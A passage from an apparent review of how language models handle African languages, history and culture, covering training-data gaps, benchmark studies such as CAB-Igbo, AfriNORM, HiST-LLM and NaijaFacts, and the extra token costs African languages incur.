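Counting Standard Arabic as an African language raises the total tenfold. It is an official language in much of North Africa, but many of the pages come from Asia, and researchers usually leave it out. Common Crawl's 0.057% must also exclude Arabic, because Arabic alone makes up more than half a percent of the archive. The case for counting Egyptian Arabic, the everyday language of most Egyptians, is stronger, but the labelling errors make the figure for Moroccan Arabic almost meaningless. Afrikaans is clearly an African language, but it has so much text that including it can make African languages seem better represented even if there is no more text in Luganda.

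### Text about Africa in English and French

Most of what a model learns about African history probably comes from English and French text, because far more text on the subject exists in those languages than in African ones. Language labels do not record where a writer lives, so developers cannot tell from counts of English and French pages how many of those pages Africans wrote.

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting pages in C4, an English-language collection drawn from Common Crawl. About half the pages came from servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 0.03% as many. This count understates Nigerian writing because many Nigerian websites use servers abroad. But even if nine out of ten Nigerian pages were on foreign servers, including them would raise Nigeria's count to only 0.3% of the American one. Server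 location also does not show what the pages are about.

In 2015 Mark Graham and colleagues mapped where Wikipedia's editors lived and which places they wrote about. They found that very few edits came from sub-Saharan Africa and that people elsewhere had written a large share of the articles about the region. An outsider's article may still be accurate and may draw on work by African historians. African newspapers, universities and governments also publish widely in English, French and Portuguese, so not all text about Africa in these languages gives a foreign view.

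Copyright may favour older and more colonial accounts. Seligman's *Races of Africa* (1930), which credited African civilisations to Hamites, is now in the public domain in Britain and the United States, while Niane's 1960 version of the Sundiata epic is still under copyright. A developer who wanted to avoid legal disputes could include Seligman's book but would need permission for Niane's. How much this affects current models is unknown, because the leading companies do not publish lists of the books they use.

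### Wikipedia and knowledge that nobody has published

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern pretraining corpus, but it affects how the rest is labelled and filtered. Labellers are often trained on it, and Penedo and colleagues used it to find each language's common words and to set the thresholds for several filters. Its rules about evidence therefore matter beyond its own articles.

English Wikipedia requires a reliable published source for any statement readers are likely to challenge. A separate rule bars original research, including interviews editors conduct themselves. A subject normally needs substantial coverage in independent sources to have its own article. The teacher in Uganda could not cite her grandmother for the clan's history, and the clan might not qualify for an article.

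Wikipedia's sourcing rules resemble the written-source rule but have a different justification. They do not rest on a claim about the past, and they allow oral tradition once a historian such as Vansina has collected and published it. They exist because the editors are mostly anonymous volunteers who cannot judge whether a witness is honest or even real. Without them, anyone could invent a family history and cite a relative as the source. The rules apply equally to oral testimony from Norway, but a Norwegian village is much more likely than an African one to have a published local history.

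In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an Indian researcher who advised the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, tried an alternative called oral citations. With funding from the foundation, he and his colleagues recorded people in India and South Africa talking about everyday matters they knew well. Editors put the recordings online and cited them in articles in Malayalam, Hindi and Sepedi, as they would cite a book. One subject was *dabba kali*, a children's game in the Indian state of Kerala. Huge numbers of people had played it, but the team found no published description. The documentary *People Are Knowledge* (2011) shows the project.

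Critics on English Wikipedia objected that a contributor's own interview was original research, and the site did not adopt oral citations as a general rule. A recording lets readers check what a speaker said, but not whether it is true. A few players' accounts would probably be enough to establish the rules of a game, but an editor would need the kind of checks that historians use to settle a disputed succession or the age of a chief's office. Each Wikipedia edition can set its own rules, so a Sepedi edition could accept recordings that the English one rejects. But models learn far more from English Wikipedia, and an article in Sepedi will not help its subject qualify for an English article.

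Much of the text in small Wikipedia editions also comes from machine translation rather than from speakers of the language. Translation software lets editors create articles quickly, even in languages they cannot read. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that volunteers who repair such articles on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

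A good Hausa translation of an English article about vaccines may be useful to readers, but it adds no local knowledge. Models trained on bad translations also learn their mistakes, which can then appear in the next batch of translated articles. Penedo and colleagues successfully cleaned the Dagbani text by removing articles that their software identified as English. The same method would miss most bad Hausa translations, because they still consist mainly of Hausa words.

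## What models say about African history and culture

To find out whether models' answers about Africa are wrong, researchers have to question the models and check the answers. A shortage of text in Igbo or Luganda does not show that the answers are wrong, because models learn about Africa mostly from English text. Researchers have checked answers about present-day culture far more often than answers about history, and have seldom asked the same questions about other parts of the world.

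### Four kinds of misrepresentation

Omission means leaving out African people, places or events that belong in an answer. A history of Nigeria that begins in 1861, when Britain annexed Lagos, leaves out everything earlier, even if every sentence in it is true. To test for omission, researchers ask a broad question and count how often the answers mention a particular subject. They also need a baseline for the count, such as a good textbook or answers to the same question about another region.

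A false statement, such as the claim that Phoenicians built Great Zimbabwe, contradicts the evidence. This is the easiest kind to test, because researchers can compare each answer with one that specialists or community members have agreed on, as the NaijaFacts test does for Nigeria.

Merging means treating distinct peoples as if they shared one "African" culture, for example by describing an Igbo funeral with Yoruba customs. Researchers can test for it with multiple-choice questions in which some wrong options are the customs of neighbouring peoples. If a model picks those options more often than the other wrong ones, it is probably confusing the peoples rather than guessing.

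One-sided framing is a selection of true statements that repeatedly gives the same limited picture, such as one of poverty. Researchers usually test for it by changing only the name of a place or person in a prompt and comparing the model's responses. Some differences are justified. For example, mentioning war in a description of Mogadishu but not Vienna is not a sign of bias, because Mogadishu has had a civil war and Vienna has not had one recently.

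Framing can be hard to separate from omission and falsehood. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) graded answers about contested events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries on a four-point scale. The lowest grade was for answers that presented a discredited version as fact. The second was for answers that softened or left out the worst of what happened, though such answers may contain no false sentences. The third was for answers that treated the discredited version as an equally good interpretation, and the highest was for answers that admitted the core facts but hedged or made small mistakes.

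Models also make ordinary errors, such as dating the Battle of Adwa, where Ethiopia defeated Italy, to 1895 instead of 1896. A mistake like this doesn't meaningfully misrepresent Africa. Errors are more significant if they lean in one direction, for instance by repeatedly crediting outsiders with African achievements, or if they are more common for Africa than for comparable subjects elsewhere. Even then, the problem may not be specific to Africa, since a model that does equally badly on Polynesia probably has trouble with any place that few people write about online.

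### Choosing and explaining Igbo customs

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues wrote 296 questions about Igbo life for a test called CAB-Igbo. They drew the questions from community sources in two states, Imo and Ebonyi, rather than the web. The largest groups were food (73), festivals and religion (67), and family (58), and the rest covered proverbs, etiquette and funerals. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team revised or removed any they could not agree on.

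One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Another is why parents may bury a child without mourning rites. Answering the second question requires knowledge of *ogbanje*, children believed to die and return to the same mother again and again.

The team asked every question both as multiple choice, with four options, and as an open question that called for an explanation in two to four sentences. Each wrong option represented a particular kind of misunderstanding. Of the 888 wrong options, 292 applied Western assumptions to Igbo life, 256 were superficial, 174 substituted Yoruba or Hausa customs, and 166 were stereotypes about Africa in general. For example, one proverb means that resources go first to the extended family and then to the nuclear family. The option based on Western assumptions was "Resources must be strictly divided into equal individual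 portions".

The team tested eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, several of Meta's Llama models, and AfriqueQwen 14B, which developers had trained further on African languages. They asked the questions in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. For the open form, they used a sample of 59 questions, which gave 177 answers per model. A native Igbo-speaking linguist graded these answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

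Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct option 97.2% of the time on these 59 questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 46 of its 177 answers (26.0%). GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time but explained correctly in only four answers (2.3%). No model except Gemini gave correct explanations in more than 4.5% of its answers. The answers in English were no better overall. The linguist classed 93% of them as mainly hallucination, or made-up content, and 4% as correct.

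One likely reason for the gap is that the options gave the answers away. On the full set of questions in English, seven of the eight models chose correctly at least 96% of the time, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that could explain almost nothing. Few proverbs anywhere recommend strictly equal individual portions, so a reader who knew nothing about the Igbo could probably rule that option out. Researchers could check this by showing models the four options without the question. If the models still did well, their multiple-choice scores would be weak evidence that they know Igbo culture.

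Strict grading may also have widened the gap. Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' answers, and it gave them an average of 0.57 out of 2 for accuracy, compared with the linguist's 0.05. They concluded that Gemini was too lenient, which is plausible, since it could explain only about a quarter of the customs itself. But with only one human grader, there is no way to know how far another Igbo speaker would have agreed. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for cultural depth as for accuracy, so the depth scores add no further information.

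The choice of models also limits the findings. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini were fast, cheap models that are now well behind the best, and none of the eight models tested could search the web. Gemini's average accuracy was about five times that of the next-best model, so later models may well do much better than any of these.

For six of the eight models, accuracy scores did not differ significantly between questions in English and the same questions in Igbo. Gemini did better in Igbo, averaging 0.78 out of 2 when everything was in Igbo and 0.24 when everything was in English.

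CAB-Igbo mainly shows that models make false statements. Uzor and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on Western norms or pan-African generalisations, but their error counts support only the claim about Western norms. In the English answers, the most common error labels were hallucination, shallow description and Western assumptions, in that order. Pan-African stereotypes and the substitution of Yoruba or Hausa culture for Igbo were less common.

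The team also tested whether models merge local cultures within Igbo culture. When models were prompted to answer as a person from Imo or from Ebonyi, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two. This result is uninformative because the correct option was the same for both states, so even a model that distinguished the local cultures perfectly would have scored the same on both.

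Uzor and colleagues did not include comparison questions, such as ones about Breton or Basque customs. They cite a 2025 test on Malaysian culture in which models were also much better at choosing answers than at explaining them, so that weakness is not specific to Africa. It remains unknown whether models know less about Igbo customs than about similarly documented customs elsewhere.

### Yoruba rules of behaviour

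A visitor who breaks a taboo can cause more serious offence than one who misunderstands a proverb. For *AfriNORM*, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 scenarios, each with three options, to test whether models know what people should and should not do among the Yoruba of south-western Nigeria. In one, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder comes in and does not greet him. The correct answer is that Ade must greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets a senior first.

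One of the two wrong options was what a person with no knowledge of Yoruba culture might think sensible, for instance that whoever enters a room usually greets those already seated. The researchers wrote it by removing the cultural details from the question and asking a chatbot. The other was a partly invented custom that sounded Yoruba, such as that Ade may not speak until the elder acknowledges him.

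| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Yoruba | Chose common sense in Yoruba | Chose the false custom in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 52.3% | 9.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.4% | 89.2% | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 9.2% |

Each of the 65 questions is worth about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5 missed one question in English and seven in Yoruba. Llama's 52% is 19 points above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, though Gali and colleagues describe it as barely above chance.

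The models' mistakes in Yoruba were more often the false custom than the common-sense option. Llama chose the false custom 25 times and the common-sense option six times. If it were equally likely to choose either wrong option, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tries. Gali and colleagues suggest that a question in Yoruba may push models towards answers that seem "cultural", but they leave this for later work. Alternatively, the common-sense options may have been easier to rule out. Either way, a Yoruba speaker who asked this Llama model about etiquette would be more likely to get a made-up tradition than Western manners.

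GPT-5's score of 98.5% in English is encouraging, but it may overstate what the model knows, because the models tested in CAB-Igbo recognised customs that they then explained badly. The researchers plan to extend AfriNORM to other African languages. They did not write comparable questions about a society outside Africa.

### How models describe African cities

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Google researchers Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) compared Africa with other continents. They looked for two kinds of erasure: omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears but is shown from only one side.

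To study simplification, they asked Google's PaLM model to describe 50 cities, 11 of them African. They used five prompts for each city and collected ten answers to each prompt, for 2,500 descriptions in all. Three raters marked which themes each description covered, and a theme counted if at least two of them marked it.

Raters found that 20.0% of the descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy, significantly more than for any other continent. They found that 21.4% mentioned culture, which included art, architecture, museums and language, significantly less than for Europe, North America and Latin America. One of the five prompts asked specifically about the city's culture, so answers to that prompt alone could account for nearly all of the 21.4%.

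This is the best evidence in any of these studies of a specifically African pattern, because the researchers gave the model the same prompts for every continent. The pattern for culture is less distinctively African than the one for the economy. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions had the least cultural content were in Africa or Asia, and Qadri and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two continents.

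The economy theme also covered both growth and poverty, so a high score does not mean that the descriptions were negative. One description called Lagos Nigeria's "commercial nerve center", which many people there would accept. It also called Lagos the capital, which it has not been since 1991. Another gave Luanda, the capital of Angola, a population of about 670,000, although several million people live there. The raters marked themes and not accuracy, so these mistakes had no effect on the results.

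To test for omission, the researchers asked applications built on PaLM 2, a later model, for travel advice. The prompts followed the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and covered seven interests, including museums, history and spirituality. None of the 280 answers named a city in West, Central or East Africa. Southern Africa appeared in 4.3% of them, always as Cape Town, and North Africa in 2.9%. Southern Europe appeared in 48.9%.

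The answers left out much of the rest of the world too. Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia also scored zero. Australia and New Zealand scored the same as North Africa, and South America scored the same as southern Africa. London was the only northern European city in any answer. A person asked to name one city for art would probably also say Paris or Florence, so these questions mostly measure which cities are most famous. A question about where to see medieval manuscripts in Africa would be a better test, because an answer that left out Timbuktu would clearly be incomplete.

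Both systems are old. The raters did their work in December 2022, when other models were already overtaking PaLM. Repeating the city descriptions with a current model would take little work and would show whether the emphasis on African economies has lasted.

### African thinkers and South African names

For *Insidious by Design*, the South African academics McKenna and Tshuma (2026) collected 112 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, mostly from the free versions, between September 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen of the answers were about development. Each chatbot answered four questions on this topic, including "How can African countries achieve development?" and "What do developing countries need?"

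McKenna and Tshuma found that the answers followed mainstream development economics. The chatbots recommended better government, infrastructure, education and a more varied economy, and often briefly acknowledged colonialism. None mentioned the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe or Frantz Fanon, the anti-colonial writer who worked in Algeria. They also did not draw on *ujamaa*, the African socialism of Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere. When they explained the difference between the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds, none gave the historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. One of the sixteen answers mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of foreign aid.

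These answers omit African thinkers, but the study cannot show that the chatbots treated them differently from other thinkers. McKenna and Tshuma do not report how many Western economists the answers named. A short answer to a general question may name nobody, and then Amin's absence is no more remarkable than Amartya Sen's or Jeffrey Sachs's. Two of the four questions also did not mention Africa, so Asian or Latin American thinkers were as relevant to them as African ones.

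A fairer test would count thinkers from every region in the same answers. It could also include a question about how Latin American countries can develop, to see whether the answers mention Raúl Prebisch, the Argentine economist whose ideas helped start dependency theory there.

McKenna and Tshuma suggest that the African tradition is too rare in the training data to come up. But they note that chatbots can write about African thinkers when asked, so the models have learned something about them. Later training, which rewards answers that raters prefer, may favour a safe checklist over a disputed theory. The study does not separate these explanations.

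The other 96 answers were short stories. The researchers gave each chatbot two openings, one about a character getting out of bed and one about a character collecting a school-leaving certificate, and varied the character's name among 12 that suggested different South African communities. They report that characters with black African names tended to live in townships, to be poor and to feel burdened by their families' sacrifices, while characters with Afrikaans names had plans and places at university.

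This would be one-sided framing, and the names allow a comparison within one country. But McKenna and Tshuma give examples without saying how many stories fitted the pattern, and their main examples seem to come from different story openings. Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets and steps outside to face the day, while Schalk, who has just finished school, schedules his first year of engineering. A story about a school-leaver is more likely to include university plans, whatever his name is. The researchers describe their work as exploratory and their findings as suggestive. A simple next step would be to give each name the same opening and count how many stories mention university plans.

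### Tests of historical knowledge

The broadest test of what models know about African history is *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024). It used about 36,000 data points from the Seshat databank, in which researchers record what scholars know about past societies. The data covered more than 600 societies, most of them from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. A typical question asked whether a society had writing in a given period. The model had to choose between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

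"Present" was the correct answer almost half the time, so a model could have done well by always choosing it. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across the four possible answers. In August 2024 the best of seven models, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
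|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 37.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% | 34.9% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 32.8% |

All four models did worse on sub-Saharan Africa than on Europe, by 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points, though for three of them the margins of error for the two regions overlap. Three of the four did even worse on Oceania. The models did best on Latin America rather than Europe, which simple Western bias would not explain. The results fit a weakness on less-studied regions better than one specific to Africa, although they do not explain the high scores on Latin America.

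The African figures also cover very little of the continent. Seshat collects data for selected areas, and only two of the 35 in this test were south of the Sahara, both in West Africa: the coast of Ghana and the Inland Niger Delta in Mali. The test included nothing on Ethiopia, Great Zimbabwe, Kongo or the Swahili coast.

Scores were also lower for later periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE but 38.7% on the period after 1500 CE. A region with mostly recent data would therefore score lower even if models knew its history as well as any other region's. Hauser and colleagues did not adjust the regional scores for this.

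No one seems to have published HiST-LLM results for 2026 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's public record of results, *HiST-LLM*, still lists seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026), a review of AI in many fields, noted that nobody had systematically tested history knowledge in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and include the best current models. Broader knowledge tests do little to fill this gap, since *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 8.4% of the questions in one popular test, SimpleQA, refer to the Global South.

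*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tested eight models on the history exam that Polish pupils take at the end of secondary school. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored over 96%, compared with an average of 44.1% for human candidates. Six of the models scored 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the difference was negligible for the top two. Models can therefore be weaker on a European country's history too, and the weakness may shrink as they improve. However, far more has been written online about Polish history than about most African history, and a school exam is easier than Seshat.

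*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that each require a list of facts. The questions were mostly about sport, entertainment, politics and film since 2000. Without an extended reasoning step, no model scored above 37%. Models did much better when given the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, so their main difficulty was recalling the facts. Since models struggle to recall lists of facts even on popular subjects, a low score on African history would not by itself show a weakness specific to Africa.

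Models do not seem to do worse on Africa when they are given the text to work from. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports a test in which seven models labelled descriptions of rituals from nine world regions. Four of the models did worse on texts about North America, and Africa did not stand out. The task required much less knowledge from training, which suggests that sub-Saharan Africa's lower scores in HiST-LLM come from missing facts rather than a general difficulty with African subjects.

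Scores also depend on the question format. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of historical ability and found that models scored much lower on global topics than on Western ones, and much lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. HiST-LLM used only multiple-choice questions, so a test of African history with open questions, like the one in CAB-Igbo, might show larger gaps.

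### Do models repeat the claim that Africa had no history?

No published study appears to have directly tested what models say about African history and culture. The closest work is an informal exercise by Africa No Filter, an organisation that campaigns against stereotypes of the continent. *What AI chatbots really think about Africa* (Makura, 2025), written by the organisation's director, describes asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's chatbot questions such as "Is Africa civilized?" and "Is Africa a slum?" The chatbots' answers rejected the most extreme stereotypes but repeatedly mentioned poverty, instability and disease. When asked which news about Africa they remembered, the chatbots mostly mentioned war, coups and famine.

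Makura's opinion piece gives no counts, and the team did not ask the chatbots about other continents. News is mostly bad everywhere, so a chatbot might also mention wars and disasters when asked about Europe. The words the chatbots often used for Africa, "resilient", "diverse" and "vibrant", could describe almost anywhere.

Current chatbots would probably reject Trevor-Roper's claim if it were put to them plainly, because historians have criticised it in print for sixty years and models have learned from that criticism. But much would depend on the wording. Ortu and colleagues tested five medium-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. With neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of the answers were no closer to the factual account than to the discredited one. When the prompts asked for the discredited version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%. Seven countries supplied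 84% of the events, and none dated from before 1900, so the study has little bearing on precolonial Africa. But it shows that a fair test would need both neutral and leading questions.

A model could also reject the claim and still write as if it were true. Researchers could test this by asking for a short history of Ghana, in a prompt that doesn't mention colonialism, and measuring how much of the answer covers the centuries before the Portuguese arrived. They could then do the same for Burma, which was also a British colony but has a long written tradition of its own. If the model gave Ghana's earlier centuries much less space, a historian would have to judge how much of the difference the surviving evidence could justify.

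## Missing language or missing knowledge

Interviewers for Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey spoke to women aged 15 to 49. When Afolabi and colleagues asked eight language models for this age range, all eight answered correctly in English, seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba. The models that failed in Yoruba could state the fact in English, so they failed because of the language. On most other questions in the same test, NaijaFacts, the models were usually wrong in English too, so better Yoruba would not have helped.

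The language effect is the accuracy lost when the language of a question changes but the fact asked about stays the same. The knowledge effect is the accuracy lost because a model lacks the fact in every language. A wrong answer in Yoruba could come from either. Researchers can check whether the model has the fact by asking the same question in English, a language it handles well. If it fails in English too, the question may just be hard, so they also need matching questions about a country on which models are more accurate.

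### Ability in African languages

To measure the effect of language alone, researchers use tasks that require no knowledge of Africa. AfroBench, a large collection of tests, covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks (Shikwambane, 2026, *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*). Azime and colleagues compared models on a shorter version with 14 African languages and seven tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, averaged 81.0 out of 100 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. The gap was only three points for recognising what a user wanted, but 21 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 22 for mathematical problems.

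Some AfroBench scores probably also depend on whether a model puts its answer in the expected form. Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the English exam questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that understands English should not do worse than guessing, so formatting errors probably explain much of that score. Similar errors may account for some of the gaps between languages.

Newer models have closed most of the gap with English on translated exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports late-2026 results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects in 42 languages. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of its English score.

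| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed the company's best results as 89.5% in Swahili and 78.9% in Yoruba. Anthropic used a different translation of the exam then, which may explain some, but probably not most, of the change. The smallest model still loses 13% of its English score in Yoruba, which matters because many African developers can afford only cheap models.

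Anthropic has not published separate scores for Hausa or Igbo. It reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Igbo, but a score 20 points lower in one language would reduce that average by only about half a point. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in both Swahili and Yoruba in its *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, which predates the latest models.

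These exams test reading more than writing, because the model only has to choose an answer. They also include few facts about Africa, so a model could score almost as well in Yoruba as in English and still know little about Yoruba-speaking places.

### What the extra tokens cost

A model that understands an African language well may still cost more to use in that language than in English. Companies usually charge developers by the token, and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, break most African words into more pieces than English ones. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted tokens in translations of the same sentences. With the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5, words averaged 1.22 tokens in English, 1.64 in Hausa, 1.87 in Swahili, 2.26 in Yoruba and 8.97 in Amharic.

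Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that handles a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words from the customer and 1,000 from the model. Somide used prices of $2.50 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes. If *F* is the average number of tokens per word, the bill for a year is

12,000,000 exchanges × 1,000*F* tokens × $12.50 / 1,000,000 = $150,000 × *F*.

The bank would pay about $183,000 for a service in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. The extra tokens also reduce how much text a model can process at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens allows about 105,000 words of English but only 57,000 of Yoruba.

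Somide compares the cost of 1,000 words in each language, which is fair only if a translation has as many words as the original, and many do not. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. If 750 Amharic words could replace 1,000 English ones, the Amharic service would cost about 5.5 times as much as the English one instead of 7.4 times. Yoruba has many short words, so its true ratio could be higher than Somide's 1.85. Comparing the total tokens in each translation would avoid this problem.

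The penalty also depends on the script. Bambara, a language of Mali, took 2.41 tokens per word in Latin letters and 10.86 in N'Ko, an alphabet that the Guinean writer Solomana Kanté devised in 1949. Developers can reduce the penalty with a better tokenizer. Amharic took 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer.

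It is less clear whether the extra tokens make models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on exam questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word, but only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Tokenizers keep words whole if they are common in the training text, so a language with little training text has both more tokens per word and less influence on the model. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the extra tokens from the effect of having little training text.

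One comparison in their results suggests that tokenization does not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 use the same tokenizer, so they split words in the same way, but R1 was also trained to work through a problem before answering. V3 scored 34 points lower in African languages than in English, while R1 scored 23 points lower. The change in training therefore removed about a third of the gap.

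### The same questions about three countries

NaijaFacts, published in November 2026, measures both effects. Native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, such as Nigeria's total fertility rate (the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates). They translated the questions into English. The team also asked about the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, using a local equivalent where changing only the country would sound odd.

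Each of the eight models answered 1,500 questions. Six were large models from American, European and Chinese companies, and two were small models adapted to Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, graded the answers and accepted figures very close to the official one. No human checked its grading, but most answers were single numbers, which left little room for favouritism.

The table shows the average accuracy of the eight models.

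| Language of the question | US | UK | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Only the language changes within a column, so the differences there measure the language effect. On Nigerian facts, the models scored 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Differences within a row measure the knowledge effect, because the language stays the same and the country changes. In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, since it is more than three times as large.

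That ratio depends on where the comparison starts. Switching the British and American questions from English to Yoruba lowers the score by about 23 points, and then changing the country to Nigeria lowers it by another 16, so language accounts for the larger loss in this order. The order matters because a model can lose only the answers it would otherwise get right, and it gets few questions about Nigeria right even in English.

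Proportions are more consistent. Moving from English to Yoruba removes 44% of correct answers about Nigeria and 46% of those about the UK and US. Changing the country to Nigeria removes about 60% of correct answers in English and 59% in Yoruba. The two effects therefore roughly multiply. Starting from the average of 49.7% on the UK and US in English,

49.7% × 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 11%,

which is close to the 11.2% that the models actually scored on Nigeria in Yoruba. The knowledge effect is still larger on this measure, but far less than three times as large.

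The balance between missing language and missing knowledge also differs greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did about as well on the British and American questions in Nigerian languages as in English, with scores ranging from 6 points lower to 3 points higher. Each scored only 28% on Nigeria in English, so almost all of their difficulty with Nigerian facts was missing knowledge. Both effects were large for Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, which lost about two-thirds of their correct answers about the UK and US when the questions were in Nigerian languages.

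### Testing the NaijaFacts conclusions

To find out whether models knew Nigerian facts but could not express them, Afolabi and colleagues repeated the Nigerian questions in each Nigerian language and asked for answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and changed by less than a point for the other languages. They infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know the fact. This goes too far, because the models answered 20.1% of the questions correctly in English and only 11.2% in Yoruba, so they must have known at least some of the facts they missed in Yoruba. Because the question stayed in Yoruba, a model could still misunderstand it or fail to connect it with what it had learned in English. Also, most answers were numbers, which are about as easy to write in one language as another.

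The researchers compared the UK with the US to check whether countries that are written about more online score better. The US has a much larger online presence, but the two scores differed by at most one point in any language. They conclude that online prominence cannot explain Nigeria's low score. But more text may make a large difference when a fact appears on only a few pages, and almost none once it appears on thousands. The UK and US could both be past that point while Nigeria is still below it. New Zealand or Jamaica, English-speaking countries with far smaller populations, would be a better control.

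The Nigerian questions also cover a narrow range of topics, because a single report, on the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, supplied 81 of the 100 answers. A model that had learned this report well could do well on the whole test, while one that had never seen it would do badly even if it knew many other Nigerian statistics. The British and American answers came from a wider range of sources.

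The final survey report came out in 2025, which may have been too late for some models' training data. The two adapted models almost certainly missed it in their original training, because they are based on Llama 3 8B, whose training data ended in March 2023. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2% correct, than on the 2024 survey, with 8.6%. But only three questions draw on the 2006 census, too few to rule out recency as a cause. A simple test would be to repeat the questions with figures from a similar survey Nigeria ran in 2018. If accuracy rose sharply, much of the apparent lack of knowledge would be due to recency, and newer models should overcome it.

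The questions about the three countries may also differ in difficulty. Five of the British answers come from legislation, and the name of a law may be easier to recall than a percentage in a survey table. Within the Nigerian set, accuracy varied widely with the kind of question. Models answered the 11 questions about how official statistics work, such as what TFR stands for, correctly 59.8% of the time. If the figures cover all models and languages, those 11 questions account for about two-fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria.

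The team also used an AI research assistant to find the British and American answers, which native speakers then checked. Such a tool may favour figures that are easy to find online, which models are also more likely to get right. None of these problems alone seems large enough to explain a 30-point gap, but together they make its size uncertain.

### Written facts that models still miss

The team's larger test, which was only in English, relies less on a single report. They wrote 118 to 125 questions about each of the 54 African countries and took most of the statistics from World Bank and Demographic and Health Surveys databases. They tested only Claude Opus 5.

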